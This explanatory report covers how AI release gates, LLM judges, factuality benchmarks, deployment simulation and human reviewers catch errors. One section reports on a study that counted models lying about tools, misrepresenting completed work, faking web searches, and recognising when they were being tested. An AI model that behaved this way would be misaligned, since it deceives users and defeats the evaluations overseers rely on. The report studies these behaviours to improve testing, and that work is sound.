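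*AGO AI Quality Gate* tested two judges on 1,200 cases each from RAGBench, a public collection of RAG answers in 12 datasets. It measured how well they detected unsupported answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 0.603, and the stronger one, GPT-4o, reached 0.783. GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts.

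The cheap judge always returned valid scores with plausible explanations, so without reference labels its operators would have had no sign of a problem. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. The reference labels are also imperfect, because language models produced them and they were only calibrated against human marks. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people adjudicate between benchmark labels and an LLM's labels for hallucinations in summaries, and concluded that fixed benchmark labels are a limited basis for such tests.

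AGO also compares each new version with the previous one. For each kind of question, it starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and then updates on the test results. If 45 of 50 cases pass, the estimate is centred on 46/52, or about 88%. AGO then draws many random pass rates from the estimates for both versions to calculate the probability that the new one is more than three percentage points worse. By default, it blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to review if the probability is at least 50% but below 80%, and otherwise promotes it.

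The paper simulated 1,000 comparisons at each of five test sizes. The new version's pass rate was five points lower on every kind of question in one scenario, unchanged in another, and five points higher in a third. A naive gate promoted the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's. The table shows AGO's results with a stricter setting than the default, which sends versions to review at a probability of 40%.

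| Test cases | Worse versions promoted, naive gate | Worse versions promoted, AGO | Unchanged versions promoted, AGO | Better versions promoted, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 52.7% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Even with the stricter setting, AGO promoted between 22.2% and 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. With the default setting, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9%, which is no better than the naive gate. This is because the estimated probability of a drop of more than three points usually reaches 50% when the observed drop is about three points, so the two gates apply nearly the same rule.

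Either setting promotes a new version unless there is evidence that it is worse, whereas a release test based on the binomial calculation rejects a system unless there is evidence that it is good enough. A gate would need about 625 test cases per version, by a normal approximation, to hold false passes to 5% in this simulation while still promoting 80% of unchanged versions. It could use fewer if it compared the two versions' answers to the same questions, a method the paper leaves for future work.

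The simulation also assumed that every case was marked correctly. Judge errors would make a deterioration harder to detect, because the measured difference between versions is, on average, the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the office's judge, a true fall of 5 points would appear as a fall of 3.25 points on average, barely more than the three-point margin.

### Thresholds based on past performance

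Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant relies mainly on software checks. Over 38 test runs, it promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. The rejected builds were the first two in the study, and both showed evidence in only 50% of the answers that required it. No other measure missed its threshold in any run, and context preservation was 100% throughout. The study shows that the gate can detect one large, obvious fault, but provides almost no evidence about whether it can detect subtler ones.

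Most of the thresholds were far below the assistant's usual performance. Task success had been 92–95% in earlier sessions and averaged 97.9% during the study, but its threshold was 80%. The share of failed tests could therefore rise from about 2% to 20% before the gate held a build.

Past performance was also a poor guide to acceptable harm, because Maiorano's assistant had not yet launched externally and its record could not show how much its errors harmed customers. If the benefits office's assistant had been wrong 5% of the time, a threshold set slightly below that performance might allow an error rate of 7%, more than three times the office's limit. Maiorano's 15-second latency threshold has a better basis, because users in internal tests consistently gave up when a response took longer than that.

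To compare the gate with human judgement, Maiorano gave two people and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 answers, of which the system had passed 40 and failed 20, without showing them its verdicts. The two people agreed with the system on 67% and 63% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.17 for one person and 0.00 for the other. The two people agreed with each other on 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.36.

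Some of this disagreement is harmless. Of the 20 answers that failed, 16 had been too slow and four had gone through the wrong part of the system or had measurement faults. A reader could not see any of these problems in the text. It is more worrying that Gemini rejected nine of the 40 answers that passed, for reasons that included truncated text and invented product features. Maiorano concludes that software checks and content checks complement each other. That is right, but the gate as built was therefore missing the kind of error that matters most in the benefits office.

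*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a related gate by the same author with deliberately damaged prompts. Removing key safety constraints cut the share of cases that followed policy by 93 to 97 percentage points, and the gate rejected both damaged versions. It also rejected a version in which policy compliance fell by only two points, about one case in a test of 60. A gate that sensitive may block many sound versions because of ordinary variation.

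Retolaza Ardanaz (2026), in *Scalable Oversight*, started instead from targets for a gate on AI summaries of customer calls at KPN, a Dutch telecommunications company. The gate had to catch at least 80% of bad summaries while failing at most 25% of good ones. Human review of 45 summaries produced 12 passes, 20 failures and 13 cases too ambiguous to classify. No threshold on either of two automatic measures of factual accuracy met both targets. The better measure caught 16 of the 20 bad summaries but failed seven of the 12 good ones. Across repeated resamples of the 32 clear cases, the best threshold for this measure ranged from 0.01 to 4.64.

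A ready-made "answer correctness" score separated good from bad answers perfectly in a public dataset, but its kappa on KPN's summaries was only 0.29. The resulting gate sent most summaries to human reviewers. This result is more useful than a high pass rate against a threshold chosen to fit the system, because KPN now knows that these measures can't replace its reviewers.

### MERCI Cards

In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose a way to combine LLM judges with human experts. For each round of testing, the team fills in a card that records the model, the prompt, the scoring rules, the results and the release decision. The judge should use at least as much reasoning as the system it scores, and it should come from a different model family, because models tend to favour output from their own family.

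The judge and the experts separately score each quality from 0 to 1. The team chooses how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them or giving the experts more weight. A release requires the judge's and the experts' scores to meet separate floors on every quality, as well as overall minimums. If the experts agree with each other too little, the team can exclude their scores from the combination and waive the release conditions on those scores.

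The trial involved Redo.io, a nonprofit that helps defence lawyers in California show racial disparities in sentencing. Ordinary software calculates the statistics, and a language model writes a report explaining them. A GPT judge scored each of 30 reports 15 times on nine qualities, and three experts scored them once each.

The judge and the experts gave similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.88, but differed widely on individual criteria, in opposite directions. The judge gave 1.00 for explaining how sample size affected the results, while the experts gave 0.80. The judge gave 0.75 for stating the limitations of the data, while the experts gave 0.96. The two limitations scores average about 0.86, which would pass a minimum of 0.80 even though the judge's score alone would fail. Setting separate minimums for judge and human scores prevents this.

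The judge's scores barely changed between repeated runs, which shows only that it was consistent. It recorded an improvement of 0.21 since the previous round, about twice the 0.10 recorded by the experts. The team had revised the prompt using the earlier scores, so the reports may have improved more under the judge's interpretation of the rules than under the experts'.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.08. Komarla and Szymanski took this as a sign that the scoring rules were ambiguous and decided to revise them instead of approving the system. They acknowledge that they failed to follow their own framework by not setting floors before seeing the scores. With a floor of 0.80 on everything, the system would have failed on limitations and on comparing statistical methods.

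The decision to continue testing was sound. However, an average quality of 0.92 could come from small weaknesses in every report or serious errors in a few, so it does not mean that 8% of reports are wrong. To apply an error limit, the team would also have to count the reports with a mistake that could mislead a court.

### Testing a whole gate

None of these studies measures how often a complete gate lets bad systems reach the public. AGO's simulation gives the chance of promoting a worse version, but the share of promoted versions that are worse also depends on how often developers produce them. Suppose every new version is either five points worse or unchanged, and AGO uses 200 cases and the stricter setting. If 10% of new versions are worse, about 3% of those promoted will be worse. If half are worse, 23% of those promoted will be. A simulation cannot show how often real new versions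 are worse, or whether real faults lower every pass rate equally or ruin the answers to one kind of question.

Single-company studies use real systems but usually contain too few failures to measure precisely how often a gate catches bad builds. Maiorano's gate caught both bad builds, but with only two, its true catch rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. The gate's own measurements also determined which builds counted as bad, so the study could not reveal a bad build that the gate had missed. One company's results also can't show how the same thresholds would work with different users, questions and consequences of error.

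An organisation can get better evidence by planting faults in whole versions of its system, as Ghafouri planted them in individual records. The benefits office could delete the appeal rules from one copy of the assistant, load last year's payment rates into another, and mix these with unchanged copies. The people running the gate should not know which copies are faulty. If the office tested 29 different faulty versions and the gate stopped them all, the office could be 95% confident that the gate stops at least 90% of faults like these. The unchanged copies would show how often the gate blocks a sound system.

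## Comparisons of test results with errors after release

A gate that stops planted faults may still pass a system that makes many errors with real users. Researchers need test results and later error rates for the same systems to find out whether passing a test predicts fewer errors in use. Organisations mostly release only the systems that pass, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have performed. Researchers can instead compare successive versions of a released system to see whether those that tested better also made fewer errors in use.

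### What factuality benchmarks count

An organisation choosing a model will probably start with public benchmark scores. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models can't use search tools. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. This is the confidence rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

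The best net score was 4.8 in November 2025 and 44 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 questions in the new version. By December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions right, so it got about 12% wrong.

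That is six times the benefits office's 2% limit, but it does not predict how often the office's assistant would be wrong, because the benchmark leaves out questions that most models can answer and the assistant could consult the office's rules. The score is more useful for choosing between models.

GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests work closer to what a RAG system does. It has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and the model must combine evidence from text, tables and footnotes. An LLM judge checks the answers against 1,275 expert-written criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported pass rates of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1.

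An answer can fail by leaving something out, so the two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's answers that failed did not necessarily contain false statements. Tasks average about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, uses a narrower measure. Models summarise articles, a detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. This method misses omissions, such as that of the transplant assessment in San Diego.

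The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA combines both approaches. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a piece of work has to meet every criterion and scores zero if it contains any material hallucination. Of these benchmarks, Harvey LAB-AA comes closest to counting materially wrong answers.

### One model, three error rates

A "hallucination rate" can mislead readers who don't know its denominator. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

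In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32.8% of questions it did not get right. The same wrong answers make up 23.8% of all questions and 25.5% of the questions it attempted.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 |
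|---|---|
| All questions | 23.8% |
| Questions it attempted | 25.5% |
| Questions it did not get right | 72.6% |

The benefits office's limit applies to the answers its assistant sends, so the middle row is the relevant one. If the office used the last row by mistake, it would think the model's error rate was almost three times as high as it really is.

The choice also affects whether an update passes a gate. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had a hallucination rate of 63.6% and got 65.4% of questions right. In the new version, the hallucination rate rose by nine points, but wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and right answers rose by the same amount. A gate that capped the hallucination rate might block the update, while a gate based on the net score would show no change. GPT-6 Astra's improvement is clearer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership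 with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. In December 2026, the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. If a small model with that rate answered only 10% of questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 8% of the remaining 90%, or 7.2% of all questions. About 42% of the answers it gave would then be wrong.

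### Difficult prompts and ordinary use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives the most detailed comparison of test results with behaviour after release. Part of the paper concerns OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports models' results on these prompts in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing.

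GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment test prompts. In ordinary ChatGPT use, 63 of every 100,000 responses contained harassment, about 1/330 of the test rate. A large gap is unsurprising when testers choose prompts for their difficulty. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts about non-violent crime, yet it wrongly complied with such requests in 11 of every 100,000 real responses.

The difficult prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would be better or worse than the last in actual use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the non-violent crime prompts rose from 11.4% to 16.3%, while the failure rate in actual use fell from 31 to 24 per 100,000 responses. Over three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 of 27 cases, which is not much better than guessing.

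### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on conversations that people had with the old one:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, using an automated audit.
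4. Fix an LLM judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the judge to count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it may not reflect how companies use the models. The researchers tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as lying about the use of a tool. The results are therefore better evidence about the forecasting method than about factual accuracy.

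When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Only 13 such cases were in categories that also had difficult prompts. The simulation predicted 12 of them correctly (92%), and the prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on that subject, so the prompts could not predict a change. Over changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases.

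Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate later observed. That is accurate enough to distinguish a problem that affects one response in 300 from one that affects one in 30,000, but not to determine whether an assistant's error rate will be 1.5% or 3%.

The researchers recorded in advance their prediction that the simulation would forecast better than the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Their preregistered measure scores a forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of incidents later observed. On this measure, the simulation did better than the assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the prediction was wrong.

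The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. A release gate is mainly meant to catch large changes, so the simulation is more useful than its average performance suggests. However, developers do not know in advance which rates will change, and the simulation will also raise some false alarms.

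Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then improved their software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 268. Before they corrected this error, the forecasts were slightly more accurate on average than assuming no change; afterward, they were slightly less accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

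### Forecasts of false statements

Five of the categories involve misleading the user about facts or the model's own work. The table gives the number of incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
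| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The simulation did badly on fabricated facts, the category closest to confabulation. It forecast that the rate would fall by half from GPT-5.2's, but the rate rose by a fifth. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from about 700,000 conversations, so chance explains little of the gap between forecast and result. Without this category, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than assuming no change.

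The judge counted a statement as fabricated only if GPT-5.4's written reasoning indicated that it was untrue. If the model told a claimant the wrong deadline and nothing in its reasoning contradicted it, the judge would not count the error. The observed figure of 322, or about one response in 310, therefore does not measure the model's rate of factual error, which could be much higher. The judge's own mistakes may also affect the forecast and the observed rate in the same way, so close agreement between them does not show that either is correct.

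The rate of lying about tools, which means inventing or misreporting results from tools such as web search, more than tripled between the two models. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, but a gate that relied on GPT-5.2's record would have missed it.

The largest error, a forecast 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, but the simulation greatly underestimated how common it would be in a later model.

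To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. Without these errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

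Tools pose a more lasting problem, because a website or file may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model should not act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, this happened only 11.6% of the time.

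Before each update, the benefits office could use the same method by replaying last month's questions with the new version of its assistant and having caseworkers mark a random sample of the answers. If the forecast might be 2.5 times too low, as it was for fabricated facts, the office would need a forecast below 0.8% to expect an error rate below 2%. It would also need a margin for sampling error. The factor of 2.5 comes from rarer behaviour in a different product, so the office should compare its own forecasts with the error rate after each release and adjust the margin.

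Like any random sample, a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Test recognition

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It labelled at most about 14% of the transcripts from simulated deployments as tests, which is within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

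A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on it. Another monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from tests of deception and similar behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found none in tests of ability, such as mathematics and question answering.

This makes test recognition a serious problem for measuring deception but probably a smaller one for factual accuracy, because recognising a test does not give a model knowledge it lacks. It might still change how often the model guesses, since most benchmarks reward guessing and models may have learned to guess on questions that look like exam questions. Williams and colleagues did not test this. Drawing test questions from claimants' own messages would also reduce this risk.

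### Leaked questions

If test questions and their answers appear in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers without being able to answer similar questions. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores on published questions with scores on questions they have kept private. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it introduced AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. Widespread leakage into training data would have made the public scores higher.

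This is good evidence that leaked questions did not distort the overall ranking, but an average over 86 models could hide a few that had memorised answers. The company had also just removed the easiest questions, which may have removed some of the evidence of leaks, because leaked questions become easy.

The answers to an organisation's own test can leak in a simpler way. If the benefits office saved its caseworkers' reference answers in the folder that the assistant searches, the assistant would find them during the test, repeat them and pass easily. Its answers to claimants' other questions would be no more accurate.

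### Distribution shift

Even a well-designed test with private questions becomes less informative as users' questions change. Williams and colleagues measured this by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with three of the newer models. The forecasts of how often the models would misbehave differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent conversations are therefore better, but old or borrowed ones are still useful, especially to outside auditors who cannot see private conversations.

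Error rates can also change without a new model. In the ChatGPT data, the typical variation in misbehaviour within one model's life was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of the variation within a model's life may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions, and some from changes in what people asked.

### NIST's comparison of laboratory and field tests

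Few evaluators have tested the same system in both the laboratory and the field. NIST (2025) did so in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), using three applications that each performed one task. A travel planner represented systems that confidently state false information, a television guide represented systems that must withhold certain content, and a meal planner represented systems that must respect a user's needs.

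NIST tested each application in three ways. It ran a fixed set of prompts, asked some people to try to break the application, and asked others to use it as they would in ordinary life. Annotators then assessed the conversations. The table shows the resulting risk scores, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break it | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
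| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

NIST warns against comparing applications with each other, because their tasks differ, but comparisons within each row are informative. The travel planner, chosen to represent confabulation, looked almost free of problems on the fixed prompts, but its risk score was more than four times as high in the field. A gate that used only the fixed prompts would have given false reassurance about it. The meal planner had a lower risk score in the field than on the fixed prompts, so the same gate might have blocked it unnecessarily.

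The fixed sets had only five prompts for the travel planner, three for the television guide and eight for the meal planner. Several of the meal planner's prompts were deliberately awkward, such as a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Larger and more representative sets might have produced results closer to those from the field. The field testers also followed NIST's instructions, so their behaviour only approximated real use.

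NIST also gave the field testers questionnaires. For the travel planner, their answers produced a risk score of 1.67, compared with 3.06 from annotators who read the same kind of conversations. The two groups answered different questions, which could explain part of the gap. But people who believe a false train time or a false benefits deadline have no reason to report it. If the benefits office held a supervised trial, it would need to ask claimants whether they were satisfied and also have caseworkers mark the answers.

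## Controlled experiments on people who review AI outputs

If the benefits office's answer gate sends caseworkers 2,000 answers a month, they must catch about 71% of the errors to keep the service within its 2% limit. Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors in AI drafts or advice and counting how many the reviewers correct or reject. In recent experiments, reviewers caught between about a third and four-fifths of the planted errors, and the highest rates were among those who could see the source text.

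### Measured catch rates

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The simulation had no comparison group writing replies without AI, so it does not show whether doctors working alone would have made fewer errors.

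*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered advice. If the whole 14-point gap came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. The trial does not give a catch rate, because the doctors wrote their own diagnoses instead of approving or rejecting a draft.

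Programmers did only slightly better than Biro's doctors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

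Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The published averages imply that these groups caught about 74%, 81% and 41% of the wrong facts, respectively. With 30% of the facts wrong, the share caught equals (accuracy − share accepted + 0.3)/0.6.

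*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), used errors that an AI system had made itself. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a RAG assistant, and could change their own answer. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions and that the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%.

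| Reviewers and task | Outputs with errors to catch | Comparison | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, replies to patients | 22% | None | 33% |
| 46 doctors, dermatology questions | 12.5% | Their own unaided answers | 34% |
| 36 programmers, code from an agent | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | Correct code and visible failures | 39% |
| 54 members of the public, LLM explanation | 30% | The two groups below | 41% |
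| 54 members of the public, full article | 30% | The other two groups | 74% |
| 54 members of the public, three paragraphs | 30% | The two groups above | 81% |

Only the last two groups would meet the benefits office's requirement of 71%, and they were checking short facts against short articles.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias (deferring too much to a machine's output) can be. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

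Lack of access to the source probably explains much of the difference between the groups in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The group with the lowest catch rate could not open the article. It also read explanations from a model that the researchers had told to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing source from the effect of the persuasive explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check independently. Omissions are especially hard to check because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

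The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers would have found more defects. *Counting the Bandages* varied the reviewer's effort directly, but the reviewer was an AI model. With no look-ups, the model caught none of the errors planted in company accounts. It caught 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A human reviewer who has time for only one look-up per draft may face a similar limit.

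When text is fluent, reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy wording as a sign of a careless answer. It is less certain whether fluency itself makes people more deferential. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The last cause is that errors are rare. People are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. These are visual tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

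### Why a more accurate system can lower the catch rate

When an AI system makes fewer errors, reviewers may search for them less thoroughly. The remaining errors may also be subtle, because developers tend to fix obvious faults first.

Reviewers may also reasonably decide that checking is no longer worth the effort. Suppose a thorough check costs £3 of a caseworker's time and prevents a £100 loss whenever an answer is wrong. The check pays for itself if more than 3% of answers are wrong, but not if 1% are. But reviewers act on the error rate they believe, which may be out of date or wrong. In another experiment with AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* told the model that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true figure was 30%. The model made about seven fewer look-ups than when it was given the true figure.

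The programming experiment offers weak evidence that human vigilance can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and visible failures brought no overall improvement in later tasks, so this result needs repeating.

A fall in the catch rate can cancel out an improvement in the system. If the office's assistant is wrong 5% of the time and caseworkers review every answer and catch 60% of the errors, 200 of 10,000 answers are still wrong after review. If an update cuts the assistant's error rate to 3% but caseworkers become less careful and catch only 30% of the errors, 210 are still wrong. The update reduces the number of wrong answers left after review only if caseworkers catch more than a third of the errors, so the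 office should measure the catch rate again after each major improvement.

### Sources, explanations and warnings

Showing reviewers the relevant source passages has the best evidence of any aid for checking text. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants given three paragraphs took 33 seconds to reach a correct judgement, compared with 46 seconds for those given the full article, and caught at least as many errors. They also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9%, by the same calculation from the averages. This does little harm if rejected answers go back for checking. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, accuracy was somewhat higher with the full text than with the paragraphs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

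Reviewers were faster still with a language model's explanation, at 25 seconds, but it roughly halved the share of errors they caught. An explanation that argues both for and against the answer might lower that share less.

Citations can mislead when they only seem to support an answer. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have concerned harder questions. Still, the finding suggests that a link to a real document is not enough. The benefits office should show the exact rule and let the caseworker see which benefits it covers.

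Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no gain in accuracy from showing people uncertainty cues with AI answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants were right 66% of the time without cues, 65% with shading on uncertain words, 65% with a score for each reasoning step and 62% with one score for the whole answer. None of these differences was statistically significant. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the step-by-step scores, participants opened the supplied links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, apparently because the scores made checking seem unnecessary. The scores came from the model that wrote the answers, and such models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

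In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three models from different developers. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that all the models share.

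General warnings that an AI system can make mistakes are easy to add but seem to achieve little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better in one study, in which people detected errors better and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. The benefits office could tell caseworkers that its assistant often misses exceptions to appeal deadlines, provided it has checked enough answers to know this.

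A clearer display may make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors sooner and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The extra confidence could discourage further checking.

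### Answering first and adding a second reader

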